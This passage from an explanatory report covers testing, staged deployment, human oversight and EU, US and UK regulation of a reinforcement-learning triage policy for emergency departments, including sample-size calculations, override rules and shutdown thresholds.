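Stress tests should use records from later years and from hospitals not used in training, because a random split of the records hides changes in practice. A policy that passes may still fail in use, because its suggestions change which patients are waiting and for how long, creating situations that were rare in the records. Zhao treats the distance between a policy and past practice as a measure of how much of the policy remains untested. Testers should state the conditions in which the policy is acceptable,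 such as up to nine arrivals an hour with normal staffing.

### How many patients a safety claim needs

Suppose the policy runs silently and misses none of 300 emergencies. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the true rate were *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* emergencies would be (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible:

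$$m = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the policy misses none of *n* = 300 emergencies, the upper 95% confidence limit on its miss rate is about 1%.

All 300 cases must be emergencies. If 1% of arrivals are emergencies of the relevant kind, the hospital needs about 30,000 arrivals, which would take just over seven months at a department with 50,000 visits a year. To make the same claim about a group that accounts for a tenth of patients, it needs about 300,000 arrivals.

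Requiring no misses in 300 emergencies can also reject a policy that is well within the 1% limit. A policy with a true miss rate of one in 200, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The hospital can allow for some misses by collecting more cases. One miss in about 470 emergencies supports the same 1% limit, as do two in about 630.

No triage nurse meets a 1% standard. In the three American departments that adopted an AI tool, nurses had rated 21% of critical-care patients level 3 or below, and the figure with the tool was 17%. A fair test of a new policy therefore compares nurses who have it with nurses who don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, each group needs about

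$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

emergencies. For 21% and 17%, that is about 1,500 in each group, or 3,000 in all. If emergencies are 1% of arrivals, the trial needs 300,000 arrivals, which six departments of that size would see in a year. Randomising whole shifts instead of patients would require more, because patients on the same shift share the same staff and the same queue.

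All these figures assume that the hospital finds out about every miss, including those among patients who went home or to another hospital.

### From silent running to a trial

Zhao recommends moving from silent deployment to limited decision support and then to a controlled study, as far as the risk allows. For triage, a cautious first live step would be to display only suggestions that rate the patient as more urgent than the nurse did. The main danger would then be overtriage.

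If that goes well, several departments could run a trial that randomly assigns shifts to have all of the suggestions or none. The trial should count missed emergencies and measure how long those patients and all others waited for a doctor. The monitoring board, which should not include the developer, would review the results at planned intervals.

### Keeping danger signs out of the reward

Some patients should never get a low rating, whatever the program estimates. Zhao argues that such hard clinical exclusions should not be enforced only through large penalties, because the program can still violate them when other rewards outweigh the penalty.

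Suppose the program loses 100 points for a missed emergency and 1 point for an unnecessary level 2 rating. It then loses the fewest points by suggesting level 2 only when it estimates the chance of an emergency at more than about 1%. If it wrongly estimates the chance at 0.5% for newly confused patients, it will let them wait. Raising the penalty for a missed emergency to 1,000 points lowers the threshold to about 0.1%, which may catch these patients but will also give a large share of the people in the waiting room a level 2 rating.

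A fixed rule avoids this. Clinicians write down which levels are allowed, *A*(*s*), for a patient with findings *s*, and the program chooses only among those:

$$\text{suggested level} = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} Q(s,a)$$

For a newly confused patient, *A*(*s*) would contain only levels 1 and 2. A nurse can read this rule, and it works even if the program's estimate is badly wrong.

Such rules increase overtriage, so the list should be short. They work only if somebody records the sign. Once every newly confused patient gets level 1 or 2, the records can no longer show whether some of them could safely have waited, so clinicians have to review the list using other evidence.

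### Who can override, and who can switch it off

Zhao writes that human oversight "is not a binary switch", and that studies should specify when clinicians can override a policy and how researchers will analyse the overrides. Experiments in which clinicians accepted half of the wrong advice suggest that a general right to disagree is not enough. A workable specification for the triage desk might look like this:

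- **Before the suggestion appears,** the nurse enters a provisional level. This takes a few seconds and preserves an independent opinion.
- **On the screen,** the nurse sees the suggested level, the findings that most affected it, any missing measurements, and whether a fixed rule applied. If the patient is unlike those in the training data, the program gives a warning and no suggestion.
- **To override,** any triage nurse can choose a more urgent level immediately and without giving a reason. Choosing a less urgent level than the program suggests requires a second nurse or a doctor.
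- **In the log,** the software stores the provisional level, the suggestion, the final level, the times, the program's version and what happened to the patient over the next 72 hours.

The number of overrides is hard to interpret by itself. If it falls, the program may have improved, or nurses may have stopped checking. A department can test whether nurses are still checking by showing them simulated cases with deliberately wrong suggestions every few months and counting how many they catch. Doing this with real patients would be unethical.

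The senior nurse on a shift should be able to switch the suggestions off at once, for example if vital signs stop reaching the program. A department also needs a monthly limit on missed emergencies that triggers a shutdown without anyone having to argue for it. Suppose a department sees 42 emergencies a month and normally misses seven of them. If the limit is 13 misses, chance alone will trigger a shutdown about once in 60 months. If the miss rate doubles, the department has about a two-in-three chance of reaching the limit in any month. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more false alarms. A monthly count is too slow for the worst failures, so every death in the waiting room should prompt a review within days.

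After a shutdown, nurses have to triage unaided. Regular shifts without suggestions would keep them in practice.

### How use changes the next round of data

Once nurses have seen the program's suggestions, their ratings are no longer independent of it. Suppose nurses working alone give level 2 to 300 of 1,000 patients with a certain complaint, and level 3 to the rest. The program suggests level 3 for all of them. If nurses who would have chosen level 2 accept the suggestion 80% of the time, only 60 patients get level 2.

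A program that imitates the new records will learn that nurses prefer level 3 for 94% of these patients, up from 70%, although much of that preference came from the program itself. Offline reinforcement learning will have only 60 records of level 2 to learn from instead of 300, and conservative Q-learning will lower its estimate of level 2's value because level 2 has become rare. Those 60 patients are also probably the ones who looked so ill that nurses insisted on level 2, which makes the hidden confounding worse.

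A triage program may correctly rate a group of patients as urgent, and fast treatment may then save them. If the program is later retrained on their records to predict deaths, it could wrongly rate the group as low risk, as the pneumonia models did with asthma patients.

The provisional level in the log partly solves the first problem, though after a year of working with the program, nurses' own judgements may come to match its suggestions. A better safeguard is to hide the suggestions at random for about 10% of visits, which allows a continuing comparison with unaided triage. However, the data would build up slowly. A department with 500 emergencies a year would have only about 50 in the hidden group, and if nurses missed ten of them, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 10% to 34%. Several hospitals would therefore have to pool their results. Each new version should go through the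 silent stage again, so the program should not retrain itself and go live automatically.

### What researchers should publish

Two reporting guidelines cover the live stages. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for early, small-scale use of AI decision support. Under this guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, how often users agreed with the system, any changes to the system during the study, and errors and risks to patients. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. Researchers must state which version of the algorithm they tested, how they handled missing or poor-quality input data, how the algorithm's output contributed to decisions, and what they found when they analysed its errors.

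Both guidelines set standards for reporting, not performance, so a study of a dangerous tool could comply with them. Neither was written specifically for reinforcement learning. Zhao's "evidence card" would fill some of the gap. It would list every part of the reward and who chose it, the effective sample size, the share of decisions without reliable support in the data, and the policies that researchers rejected. It would also name the most advanced stage of testing the policy had reached, so that readers would not mistake a simulation for a clinical result.

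### European Union law

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs for at least six months. At the department with 50,000 visits a year, six months of logs would contain only about 250 emergencies, too few for the 300-case test.

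These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the deadlines but left Article 14 and the triage entry unchanged. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026. AI systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as many medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. On a plain reading, a triage program in both categories has to meet the earlier date.

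Systems already in use by the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The amendments also let developers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough and they delete the sensitive data afterwards. Without such data, a hospital could not easily check whether a policy undertriages one ethnic group more than another.

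The Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) applies separately. It puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and in class III if those decisions could cause death or irreversible harm. An outside body must assess software in any of these classes. If a triage program is also listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the developer follows the device procedure, and the assessors check the Act's requirements as part of it.

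A hospital that builds a tool for its own patients can avoid most of the device rules if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. The Annex III entry matters most here because it keeps the tool in the high-risk category. But the Act lets developers of such triage systems assess their own compliance, so a tool built in-house could reach patients without outside assessment under either law.

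### American and British rules

In the United States, decision-support software is not legally a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a health professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation.

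A triage policy would almost certainly fail the last criterion, independent review. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and devices, does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet this criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. It adds that urgency increases automation bias. Its examples of regulated devices include a program that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient to a major centre. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain, provided it meets the other criteria, but it does intend to regulate software that does the same for back pain after an injury. A deep Q-network would also be hard to review independently even without time pressure.

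The FDA's guidance is not binding, but it is the best indication of how the agency will apply the law. A program that also tracked waiting patients' oxygen levels hour by hour would fail for another reason, because the FDA treats repeated measurements as a signal, though not a single set of vital signs taken at the desk.

For models that change after approval, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) lets a developer submit planned changes in advance. The plan describes each change, how the developer will build, test and introduce it, and its likely effect. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each. Yearly retraining on new records might fit such a plan, but a new reward would be harder to justify because it changes what the policy is trained to achieve. Broader guidance on managing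 AI devices throughout their use is unfinished. The FDA aims to finalise it in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

This system is poorly suited to hospitals that train models on their own records. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes a proposal by Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Congress would regulate these models, but under different rules from those for commercial devices.

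The United Kingdom is revising how it regulates AI in healthcare, but the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, remain the underlying law. In September, the MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), which contains recommendations for a new framework. The commission's remit extended beyond devices to accountability, clinical practice and how hospitals govern AI. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October and set out first steps, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but this does not by itself change the law. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that the MHRA has also opened a new phase of its AI Airlock programme, which will focus on monitoring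 AI devices after they reach the market.

### The cost of waiting

Industry groups object that demands like these keep useful tools from patients. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay access and discourage investment. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates* reports that MedTech Europe, the device makers' trade association, has similarly complained about unclear and duplicated European rules. The association wanted the AI Act's high-risk duties postponed to August 2029.

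Both groups represent companies that would benefit from lighter rules, but the objection is serious because current triage is so inaccurate. Suppose a policy would cut the share of missed emergencies from 21% to 17%. A department with 500 emergencies a year would recognise 20 more of them. If 100 departments waited a year for trial results, nurses would miss about 2,000 emergencies that they could have recognised with the policy.

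By the same calculation, if the policy raised the miss rate by four points, 100 departments that adopted it without a trial would miss 2,000 more emergencies in a year, and might not notice. Old records cannot reliably show whether the policy would raise or lower the miss rate. Hospitals could also spend money and nurses' time for nothing, since accurate tools in Copenhagen and Maastricht made little or no difference once staff had them.

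The objection is strongest against delays that produce no evidence. Having two agencies check the same document does not make patients safer, and the 2026 European amendments remove some of that duplication. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce itself writes that rules can be badly calibrated "in either direction", and wants patient safety and clinician oversight to be central to their design. A silent trial delays the benefits, but it can begin as soon as the software works, and it exposes no patient to the policy's advice. In the randomised trial, half of the patients would get any benefit. If the policy worked as hoped, withholding it from the other half would lead the six departments to miss about 60 more emergencies during the year.
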